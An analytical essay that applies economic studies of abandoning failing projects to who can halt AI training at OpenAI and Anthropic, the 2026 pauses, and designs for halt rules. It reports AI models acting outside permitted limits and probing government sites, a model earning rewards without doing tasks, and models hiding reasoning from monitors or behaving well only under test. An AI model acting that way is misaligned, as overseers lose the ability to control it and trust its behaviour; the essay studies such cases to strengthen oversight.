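Another way to study motives is to compare people who have more to lose by stopping with people who have less. In 2004 Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein made this comparison using data on 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Some belonged to established companies with several products, and others to young firms that had never brought a drug to market.

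The young firms were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that it works. However, their second-phase results were less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to the third phase or won approval. Worse drugs alone don't explain this pattern, because young firms that judged their drugs as strictly as other firms did should have dropped more of them after the first phase, and they dropped fewer. The pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves, which could continue without persuading outside investors.

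Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their firm's only viable drug. This fits Adner and Levinthal's observation that an executive with twenty projects finds it easy to drop one. But the finding doesn't show why the managers of single-drug firms were reluctant. If the drug fails, the manager may lose his job and his standing, and he has to accept that years of work came to nothing. People who found a company around one drug are probably also more optimistic about it than people who manage many drugs.

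Venture capitalists invest in rounds so that they can stop funding a company if it does badly. Isin Guler's 2007 study found that they became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds, even when the prospect of a good return declined. Earlier rounds may lower the remaining cost of building a company, which would justify some extra patience, but worse prospects should have made investors less patient.

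Guler traced the problem partly to politics within venture capital firms and to their relations with other investors. This weakens the argument that dividing the money between funders makes a threat to stop credible. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second lender has no reason to protect the first, but venture capitalists who expect to invest together again may well have reason to protect each other.

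Banks allow a better test because their accounts show how strong the motive is. In a 2005 article on Japanese lending in the 1990s, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that firms in poor financial condition were more likely to get additional credit, especially when the bank itself was weak.

The reason lies in the rules on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank has made loans of 1,000 and must hold capital of at least 8% of its loans. It has 85, just above the minimum of 80. If it writes off a bad loan of 10, its capital falls to 75 while the requirement falls only to 79.2, and the regulator may step in. If it instead lends the borrower a little more to cover the interest, its reported capital stays at 85. A bank with capital of 120 could write off the loan and remain well above the minimum, so it has much less reason to pretend the loan is good.

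Self-justification doesn't predict that persistence will depend on a capital ratio, so the finding that it does is unusually good evidence that lenders keep bad loans alive on purpose. Peek and Rosengren also found the behaviour more common where the bank and the borrower belonged to the same group of affiliated companies, so loyalty or shared ownership may have played a part. Neither finding shows that individual managers were protecting their reputations, as they do in Rajan's account of bank lending. A bank that falls below the minimum capital ratio is in trouble even if nobody blames the person who made the loan.

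### When everyone can see the results

Hidden information can't explain much in professional basketball, where anyone can look up how a player has performed. National Basketball Association teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. An early choice is valuable, and a team can use it only once. Staw and Hoang reported in 1995 that teams gave more playing time to players they had chosen early, and kept them longer, even after accounting for performance. They attributed this to sunk costs.

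Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, argue that researchers can't establish escalation without first accounting for rational explanations for the firm's behavior. One such explanation is that draft position contains information about a player's ability. Suppose scouts expected one player to average 20 points a game and another 10, and both averaged 12 in their first season. If the scouts' forecast and a season's results are equally reliable, the team's best estimates are now 16 and 11, so it should still prefer the player it chose earlier. After four such seasons, the results deserve four times the weight of the forecast, and the estimates are 13.6 and 11.6. The team's preference should shrink from five points to two, but not disappear.

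After testing several alternative explanations, Camerer and Weber found that some escalation remained, though less than Staw and Hoang had reported. Guenzel still thinks the data don't rule out high initial expectations combined with slow learning. Even if the effect is real, it isn't clear whose decisions cause it. Coaches decide who plays, and a coach may use an expensive young player because the executives who chose him expect it. Supporters may also want to see a famous player even if he isn't the best available.

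Mutual fund managers' returns are just as public, so they can be used to test how reputation affects managers who can hide almost nothing. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 managers in the early 1990s. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he lost his fund and then left fund management or moved to a smaller fund, which happened in about 15% of the cases they observed each year. Poor returns made termination more likely, and returns mattered more for younger managers, whose ability employers knew less about.

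The young fund managers in Chevalier and Ellison's study took fewer risks of their own than older managers and held more conventional portfolios, unlike the "impetuous youngsters" of Prendergast and Stole's model. They had good reason to be cautious, because a young manager's chance of termination rose steeply as his returns fell below average but dropped only slightly as they rose above it. Suppose his chance of losing the fund is 15% with average returns, 30% if he falls 10 points short and 12% if he does 10 points better. A bet with equal chances of gaining or losing 10 points raises his chance of termination from 15% to 21%. At the same level of performance, young managers were also more likely to lose their funds if they held an unusual mix of industries.

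This evidence shows that some employers punish boldness, which removes the incentive that Prendergast and Stole's model gives managers to make bold changes. It doesn't refute the model, because the model assumes that the market reads such changes as a sign of good information. The evidence also counts against a general tendency to gamble for resurrection, although a manager who was already certain to lose his fund might still have gambled.

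### When luck raises the price

Guenzel's study of mergers is the most careful field test of the sunk cost effect among senior managers. It found that buyers were slower to sell the acquired business when market movements had raised the purchase price after the agreement. The rational explanations all predict that such movements shouldn't matter.

Guenzel's 2020 draft covers 558 American acquisitions, half of which the buyer later sold. The median price was $99 million, and an average of 105 days passed between agreement and completion. The difference between the lower and upper quartiles of market movements in that period was 8.5 percentage points, or about $8 million on the median deal if the buyer's shares moved in line with the market.

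In Guenzel's model, a manager with no attachment to a business sells it as soon as it is worth less to the firm than to a buyer. To an attached manager, selling feels like losing a fixed share of the purchase price. If that share is 5% and the firm paid 100 million, he keeps the business until a sale would gain the firm more than 5 million. If luck had raised the purchase price to 110 million, he would wait until the gain exceeded 5.5 million.

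Market movements might affect later sales for some other reason, such as a lasting change in business conditions. Guenzel checks this with mergers that fix the price in dollars and adjust the number of shares, so that a market movement before completion doesn't change what the buyer pays. Market movements didn't predict later sales in those mergers, and movements after completion didn't predict them in the original sample either.

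Guenzel separately analysed the years before and after a change of chief executive. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of cost shocks reduced the rate of sale by 13% under the chief executive who had made the acquisition and by 7% under a successor. The 7% figure was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect was also about twice as large in firms with easy access to money (13%) as in firms without it (6%). Guedj and Scharfstein found a similar pattern among young drug firms, but interpreted it as a conflict between managers and shareholders. Cash makes it easier to persist for any reason, so these patterns don't show why managers persisted.

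Reputation models do not easily explain these results. In the models of Boot and of Grenadier and colleagues, selling is embarrassing because it suggests that the manager chose badly or had a poor project. The 2020 draft reports that the cost shocks were unrelated to measures of the manager's quality or the acquired business's quality, so they should not have made selling more embarrassing.

There is a way round this objection, which Guenzel accepts in the published version. Directors may themselves be influenced by sunk costs. If they think worse of a chief executive who sells a business after paying 110 million for it than after paying 100 million, executives who care about their careers will respond to that bias even if they don't share it. The experiments in which people trusted those who persisted make this more plausible.

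Guenzel looks for signs of career concerns by comparing chief executives of different ages, because younger ones have more of their careers ahead. The effect was no stronger among the younger executives. Chevalier and Ellison's results support the assumption that young managers worry more about dismissal, at least in mutual funds. But in Prendergast and Stole's model, managers become more rigid with experience, so Guenzel's result is not evidence against their version of career concerns.

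The effect was stronger at smaller firms. An increase in cost reduced the rate of sale by 16.1% among the smallest quarter of buyers, 11.9% among the middle half and 8.2% among the largest quarter. Guenzel treats size as a sign of the chief executive's sophistication, since executives of larger firms earned more and had more often attended a top university. He concludes that psychology is an important part of the explanation, though he warns that the groups are small. Smaller firms may also have weaker boards, which would be less able to restrain a chief executive, whether biased or self-interested.

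The cost of this attachment is uncertain. Guenzel estimates that firms whose purchase had become more expensive sold it an average of 87 days later than they otherwise would have (median 38 days). Over that period, their shares underperformed their industry by 3.9%. He calls this only suggestive, because falling shares may have prompted the sale and a firm can't bring forward a negotiated sale at will.

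The estimated delay of a few weeks or months is short compared with the 21 months that work continued at V.C. Summer after Bechtel's warning, but it covers only the effect of a chance increase in the price. All the buyers also paid the agreed price, so comparing lucky buyers with unlucky ones can't measure its effect. If attachment grows in proportion to the total paid, the agreed price would cause most of the delay.

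### How much each motive matters

In a 2012 meta-analysis of several decades of research on escalation, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found support for most of the proposed causes, including psychological ones and features of the project itself. Experiments are a poor basis for ranking agency and psychological motives by the size of their effects. Someone who offers participants $50 to hide bad news will probably find a larger effect of self-interest than someone who offers $5, and we can't infer from either result what a chief executive would do to keep his job.

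Field studies measure motives at their real strength, but they rarely show what the manager knew. Guenzel cites an estimate by Cronqvist and Pély that up to 77% of sales of acquired businesses could be "corrections of failure", because the firm received less than the business had been worth before the acquisition, after adjusting for the market. This shows that many acquisitions went badly, but not that firms held on to them for too long, since a firm can sell a bad purchase at the right time. Proving delay would require the continuation value in earlier years, which Guenzel lacked the cash flow data to calculate.

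Internal documents, such as Marsh's notes on the V.C. Summer project, could show what managers privately expected. But such documents seldom become public without an investigation, and investigators look for the worst cases. Managers who expected a recovery and were wrong leave no comparable record.

The evidence therefore shows most clearly that persistence depends on who made the original choice, and that banks with a strong reason to hide losses do so. It distinguishes much less clearly between a manager protecting his reputation and one deceiving himself. A board can make some decisions without knowing which it has. Giving the halt decision to someone who did not start the project should weaken both motives, provided he has no reason of his own to end it. But paying for an early warning helps only if the manager recognises that the news is bad.

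## Who can halt work at an AI firm, and what they stand to lose

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman is also responsible for the company's growth. A halt decision (stopping or suspending a model's training, internal use or release) therefore begins with someone who may lose a good deal by making it.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

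*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but doesn't make the decisions. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A memorandum that OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general in October 2025 makes this power explicit.

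Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that such people find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

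The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but the events that led OpenAI to stop work in 2026 happened earlier, during training and testing. The committee might be able to stop a training run by demanding a change in safety procedures, though executives could dispute that more easily than a halt to a release.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints and can remove the other four. The trust's four directors can therefore outvote the founders' three, although the founders helped choose the first trustees.

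It is less clear who would decide to hold back a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on such questions. The trust could replace directors who let a bad release through, but doing so would probably take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

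Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Adner and Levinthal's argument about executives with many projects suggests that Alphabet's executives might find it easier to hold back a model than executives at a company that sells little besides models.

### Promises to pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first written in 2023, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The top level is "critical" (The Next Web, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached this level until it had worked out further safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level for cybersecurity, and paused some of the work. It also began rewriting the framework. Most of the text dated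 from when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded what its safety controls could handle. Firstpost reported that the third version, from February 2026, dropped that requirement. Anthropic still promised safeguards and published safety evaluations. Its main argument, which PC Gamer quotes, was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

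Unlike Dewatripont and Maskin's bank, Anthropic withdrew its promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. The argument that a pause by one firm would achieve little may be right. But it assumes that rivals will keep going, and within six months both firms had paused some training in the same few weeks.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023 and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still disagree about exactly what happened.

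The case of OpenAI's board shows that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and be unable to make the removal last. One possible reason is entrenchment, as Shleifer and Vishny describe it, because staff and investors may have been more loyal to Altman than to the board. The board was not trying to halt a model, so the case can't show whether it would have succeeded in halting one.

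A board that ordered a halt against the chief executive's wishes would also need engineers to carry it out, and many of them might now do so willingly. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the request (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

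### What directors and outsiders can know

In 2023, the directors complained about what Altman told them, but in 2026 the company itself sometimes learned late that its models had acted outside their permitted limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the spring, OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice this. In July, models acted outside their limits again, in an incident that affected another AI company, Hugging Face. Yang reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that researchers took about a week to discover it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had suitable monitoring tools but had not applied them to that test because it had underestimated the model.

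Tests can also miss problems that later appear in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

Bad news can also fail to reach the people who can halt work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), but that human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the board had asked executives whether monitoring had found anything serious, they could have honestly but wrongly said no.

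OpenAI's monitoring has since become faster. When a model acted outside its limits on 20 September, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Outsiders usually see what a firm agrees to show them. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has had more access than most. In March 2026 it reviewed the unredacted text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of the company's models, and thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). In May it was more critical of another Anthropic report's section on the risks of automating AI research, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the section relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published,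 including a survey of its own staff. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other work.

In its review of that section, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, but readers cannot check that evidence. METR later covered the subject again in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

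### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The table lists the main pauses by the date the firm announced them.

| Announced | Firm | What it paused | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
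| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement | OpenAI |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused at the announcement | Anthropic |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | Until 1 October | Qianlong, BNN Bloomberg |

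OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as the main reasons for the August pauses. Altman told reporters that no single event was decisive, and that several observations had shown "various degrees" of misalignment, meaning that models were not behaving as their developers intended.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure for either. It estimated that monitoring a model's use needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the use itself. Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

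OpenAI could resume work on Astra piece by piece as each part met the new security standard. The largest run had to wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended, but OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. That was about a month after OpenAI first announced that it was slowing work on the model. The highest danger rating therefore delayed the model but didn't stop it, which is compatible with a framework that required a pause for further safeguards.

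KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI said in September it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. It planned a new training run, with more measures to constrain the model, instead of restarting the affected one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services were unaffected. Before resuming, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

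Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the September pause at 11 days. If that is correct, the pause began on the day of the incident, five days before the announcement, and the public did not learn of its end until 22 days later. Outsiders also struggled to date the August pause because, according to Shepparton News, OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked when it had begun.

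In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to product work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

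After the incidents it reported in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed the tests once it had new safety practices in place, but some training environments still had to wait for manual review or better monitoring.

Throwing away three days of training costs far less than abandoning a half-built reactor. Anthropic could return to a copy of the model saved before the problem appeared, so it kept almost all of its earlier work. OpenAI probably lost more by not restarting a run, though how much more depends on how far the run had got.

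Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". In each case, the firm that paused also decided when it had done enough to resume.

### Could safety be a cover story?

Liu (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that some online commenters suspected firms would start to cite safety as the reason for halting training runs that had gone badly. Liu noted that outsiders can hardly tell such a halt from one made for safety.

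Suppose a firm begins 1,000 training runs and 200 of them disappoint. Real safety problems stop 10% of the good runs and 10% of the disappointing ones. The firm also stops half of the remaining disappointing runs and falsely cites safety as the reason. Then 80 good runs and 110 disappointing ones end in a safety pause, so an outsider who hears of a pause should put the chance that the run was disappointing at 58%. If the firm never used safety as a cover, the chance would be 20%. The reasoning is the same as in Grenadier and colleagues' model of quitting in a crowd. Firms that pause only for real safety problems suffer too, because outsiders are also suspicious of their pauses.

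The facts mostly count against this explanation of OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI began releasing Astra within weeks, and the largest run had not started, so there were no results from it to disappoint anyone. The September pause is harder to judge, because OpenAI gave up the affected run and outsiders could not see how well it had been going.

A pause may also cost a firm less than the length of the delay suggests if the firm is short of computing power, because computers that are not training a model can serve customers. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). This doesn't make the stated reasons for a pause false.

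### Doubts among the staff

By November, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to whether they should release their strongest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both firms had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

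OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither firm said in its reply what evidence would lead it to stop.

Mills's sources can't show how common these views are, because people who speak to reporters about such a debate are more likely to be worried than those who stay silent. Their accounts do suggest that concern extends beyond the safety teams' formal reports. They also make the "disappointing run" theory less likely as a general explanation, since the sources complain that the models have become too capable to control.

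One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the firms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would then have no release to halt, even though the company would still be using the models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### How far the economic models fit

Conclusions about AI firms drawn from the models of failing projects are inferences, because the models were not built to describe these firms and few of the relevant facts are public.

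In Halac and Kremer's model, the manager sees every failure and chooses whether to hide it. Executives at AI firms probably know much more than their directors, since they receive the test results first, but the spring and July incidents suggest that they don't see every failure. A contract that rewards executives for reporting bad news would not have helped in the weeks when nobody had noticed anything wrong. Firms also can't hide every failure they find. OpenAI, for example, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. Executives can more easily hide a problem that stays inside the firm.

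Evidence about a model's safety seems to arrive mostly as bad news, when the model does something it shouldn't. Each quiet month is therefore encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how well the firm monitors the model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and an unsafe model has an 80% chance of acting outside its limits during a month of testing. If the firm would detect this only 25% of the time, a quiet month raises the chance that the model is safe to 56%. If the firm would detect it 95% of the time, the chance rises to 81%. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors, which would make a quiet month even less reassuring.

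Progress in capability, by contrast, brings good news, because staff and investors can recognise new abilities at once. This may make an AI project harder to stop than one of Halac and Kremer's bad projects. The manager of a bad project can point only to the absence of known failures, whereas an AI developer's unsafe model may also be the best it has ever made.

The effect of a halt on an executive's reputation is less clear. In Halac and Kremer's model, stopping proves that the project was bad. But investors learned from OpenAI's August announcement that Astra might be exceptionally powerful, which doesn't prove that the project was bad. Nolan thought the two firms seemed to be competing over which could look more attentive to safety without falling behind. A short pause may therefore do little harm to an executive's reputation, or even improve it. Admitting that the firm couldn't make its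 best model safe would probably do far more harm, especially with a stock market listing ahead. If that is right, executives will readily announce short pauses and resist permanent ones. The record so far fits this prediction, but it would look the same if safety had required only short pauses.

The order of events in August also resembles quitting in a crowd. On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so the pause had probably begun before its 14 August statement. The two statements are compatible, because the pause was meant to put safeguards in place. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the firm wanted time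 to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its testing environments. Disclosing a pause is less embarrassing after a rival has done so, but Anthropic was also still investigating its incidents, and the dates aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

People whose wealth or position depends on staying ahead benefit from delay in stopping a dangerous model. Liu reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion. If firms gamble for resurrection, the one under more pressure should take more risks. Yet OpenAI announced its pause first, and its pause was broader. One reason may be that it was also losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more OpenAI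 researchers would have left without a pause. By 2026 some OpenAI employees were putting pressure on the firm to slow down, much as employees had pressed it to keep Altman in 2023.

The largest conflict may be between the firm as a whole and everyone else. Suppose that continuing a training run risks an accident that would cost 20 billion in total, of which the firm would bear a tenth. A pause would remove the risk and cost the firm 300 million. The firm should pause if the chance of an accident is above 1.5%, but if it counts only its own losses, it will pause only above 15%. A board that served its shareholders perfectly would use the 15% threshold, so giving directors better information or more power over the chief executive would not close this gap. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are meant to narrow it by giving some power to people with duties other than serving shareholders.

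If a rival would take the paused firm's customers and run half the same risk, a pause would prevent only half the expected harm, and the threshold that counts everyone's losses would rise from 1.5% to 3%. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February. Pachocki, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gives a different reason to continue. He says powerful and well-behaved AI will be needed to defend against other AI, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". An executive who simply wanted to keep going could use either argument. To judge the argument about rivals, a board would need to know how they respond when one firm stops, and the pauses of 2026 were too short and too close together to show that.

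## What the models imply for rules on halting AI development

A firm can adopt a halt rule without knowing how its rivals will respond. The rule fixes in advance what evidence leads to a halt, who decides, and how work may resume. The models of failing projects support several features of such a rule, but each feature depends on an assumption that may not hold at an AI firm.

### Who decides

Someone who started a project, or whose pay depends on it, has a reason to continue it. New chief executives sell their predecessors' bad acquisitions, and new fund managers sell losing investments they inherited, so a firm should give the halt decision to someone else. This works only if that person can find out how the project is going and has no personal reason to end it. Li argues that a newcomer may end a sound project to look perceptive. A safety officer has a similar incentive if she would take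 the blame for an accident but get no credit for a successful model.

The firm must also choose how many people it takes to order a halt. Suppose three people examine each new model independently. Each recognises an unsafe model 60% of the time and mistakes a safe one for unsafe 5% of the time. If any one of them can order a halt, they will stop 94% of unsafe models and 14% of safe ones. If two must agree, they will stop 65% of unsafe models and fewer than 1% of safe ones. When one model in ten is unsafe, letting any one of them order a halt is better if missing an unsafe model does more than about four times as much harm as halting a safe one. But three people who read the same briefing will probably miss the same things, so letting any of the three order a halt would be little better than relying on one person.

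A firm could require more agreement to resume work than to stop it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a threat to stop becomes credible when a project needs a second lender who knows less about it and has no stake in the first loan. A firm could likewise require approval from someone outside the project before training restarts. That person may refuse good projects as well as bad ones because she can't tell them apart.

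### Triggers that managers cannot hide

If bad news reaches executives and whoever can halt work at the same time, the executives can't conceal it. An automatic alarm to a board committee would do this. Halac and Kremer's model of private failures supports the idea and shows why later exposure is a poor substitute. A manager who hides a failure keeps his reputation until outsiders discover it. He then loses what he would have lost by admitting the failure at once, so the risk of discovery gives him little reason to be candid.

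A penalty for concealment changes this. In Halac and Kremer's bad-news example, each failure costs 1, a bad project fails 1.8 times per unit of time on average, and hiding a failure gains the manager at most 0.15 per unit of time. Suppose each further failure has a chance *q* of exposing him, and he then pays an extra penalty *F* for having hidden the earlier ones. He will never hide a failure if

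1.8*qF* ≥ 0.15,

or *qF* ≥ 1/12. If the chance of exposure is one in four, a penalty equal to a third of the cost of one failure is enough.

Automatic triggers work only if they measure the danger and someone acts on them. At Anthropic, monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags. A rule that halts work when a model reaches a certain test score gives the firm a reason to test less thoroughly, or to choose tests on which the model will score below the threshold. The firm can reduce this incentive by also halting work when a test is missing or late, and by letting someone outside the project choose the tests.

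### Protecting and rewarding people who report bad news

An engineer often suspects that something is wrong before any alarm goes off. Suppose that a correct report earns her a reward *W* and a false alarm costs her *L* in lost goodwill or promotion. If she cares only about her own gain, she will report when her chance of being right exceeds

*L*/(*L* + *W*).

If checking a report costs the firm 1 million and missing a real fault costs it 20 million, the firm should want employees to report anything with more than a 5% chance of being real. If a false alarm costs an employee 100,000, the reward for a correct report has to be 1.9 million to make reporting worthwhile for her at that threshold. If a false alarm costs her only 5,000, a reward of 95,000 is enough. Protecting employees who raise false alarms is therefore much cheaper than relying on large rewards for correct reports.

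Levitt and Snyder's payment to executives for an early warning has a similar purpose. Neither scheme helps with faults that nobody has noticed or that an executive has explained away to himself. Large rewards can also backfire, because people may flood the firm with trivial reports or let a small problem grow until reporting it pays more.

The White House has so far relied on threats. Its task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI firms in October 2026 to report incidents. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such a threat helps if the government is likely to discover what a firm has hidden. Otherwise, a firm that would suffer for reporting an incident is still safest saying nothing.

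### Reviews after which work stops unless someone renews it

In Halac and Kremer's model, a project continues as long as no one speaks up. A firm can reverse this by giving every project an end date and requiring its managers to show why work should continue. Altman proposed something similar for the industry at a UN Security Council briefing, where he said developers should defer training a model unless they can make an extremely strong case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026).

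Green and Taylor's deadlines and Adner and Levinthal's fixed criteria both support this rule, but they work only if the board keeps its word. On the review date, the board may well prefer to renew a mediocre project because most of the money has already been spent. If it does this a few times, managers will treat the review as a formality. They may also use the weeks before it to prepare a persuasive case instead of looking for faults.

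The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly problems arise. Suppose a review costs 2 million in lost work, a new fault appears once a year on average, and each fault costs 1 million a week until a review finds it. With *n* evenly spaced reviews a year, a fault lasts 26/*n* weeks on average, so the expected yearly cost in millions is

2*n* + 26/*n*.

This is lowest when *n* is about 3.6, or one review every 14 weeks. If faults appeared four times as often, the firm should hold reviews twice as often, about every seven weeks. An annual review that suits a power station may therefore be much too slow for AI models. Even frequent reviews can't replace alarms, because a model may do serious damage in a day.

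### Reversible pauses and terms for resuming

Arrow and Fisher's argument for delaying a dam also supports pausing a model's training if the firm can learn something during the pause, for example by testing a saved copy.

The firm also needs the technical means to stop. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling is useful because someone whose only option is a full shutdown will hesitate to act on weak evidence.

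A firm can require a set number of clean test weeks, in which the model does not visibly misbehave, before it resumes development. Suppose that after an incident, the engineers are 80% confident that they have fixed the model, and the firm wants to be 99% confident before it resumes. If a model that is still faulty would visibly misbehave in half of all test weeks, each clean week doubles the odds that the fix worked, and five clean weeks are enough. If it would visibly misbehave in only one week in five, the firm needs 15. Better monitoring can therefore shorten a pause considerably. But if the model behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested, clean weeks are not evidence that the fix worked.

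Terms like these keep a pause from ending just because everyone is impatient, or from dragging on because nobody wants to take responsibility for restarting. They fail if the firm rewrites them once they become expensive to follow. Some changes will be sensible, as McGrath and colleagues argued about projects that produce surprises. To separate these from excuses, a firm could require that someone who doesn't benefit from resuming approve any change.

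### What to disclose

Publishing more about a project usually makes a failure harder to hide. The exception is Halac and Kremer's finding that a weak public forecast can make concealment more harmful on average when managers are waiting for bad news.

The same could happen with safety ratings. Suppose an auditor examines a model for a few days and rates it "low risk". The firm would have released the model anyway, so the rating changes nothing at first. Six months later, an executive learns of a serious fault. Admitting it will hurt him more than it would have without the rating, because investors had believed the auditor.

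The result holds only if the forecast is too weak to change what the firm does. In Halac and Kremer's example, the firm would not have started the project if the forecast had put the project's chance of being good below 1/3. The result is a reason to prefer thorough audits that can block a release, and to publish incidents as they happen as well as verdicts in advance. It isn't a good argument for secrecy, because the harm was also small.

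Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a related point, without using the model, in an interview with Rubio-Licht (2026) for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. She said outside testers can't change how companies behave unless the companies have to fix what the testers find. Otherwise, testing could become "a checkbox exercise".

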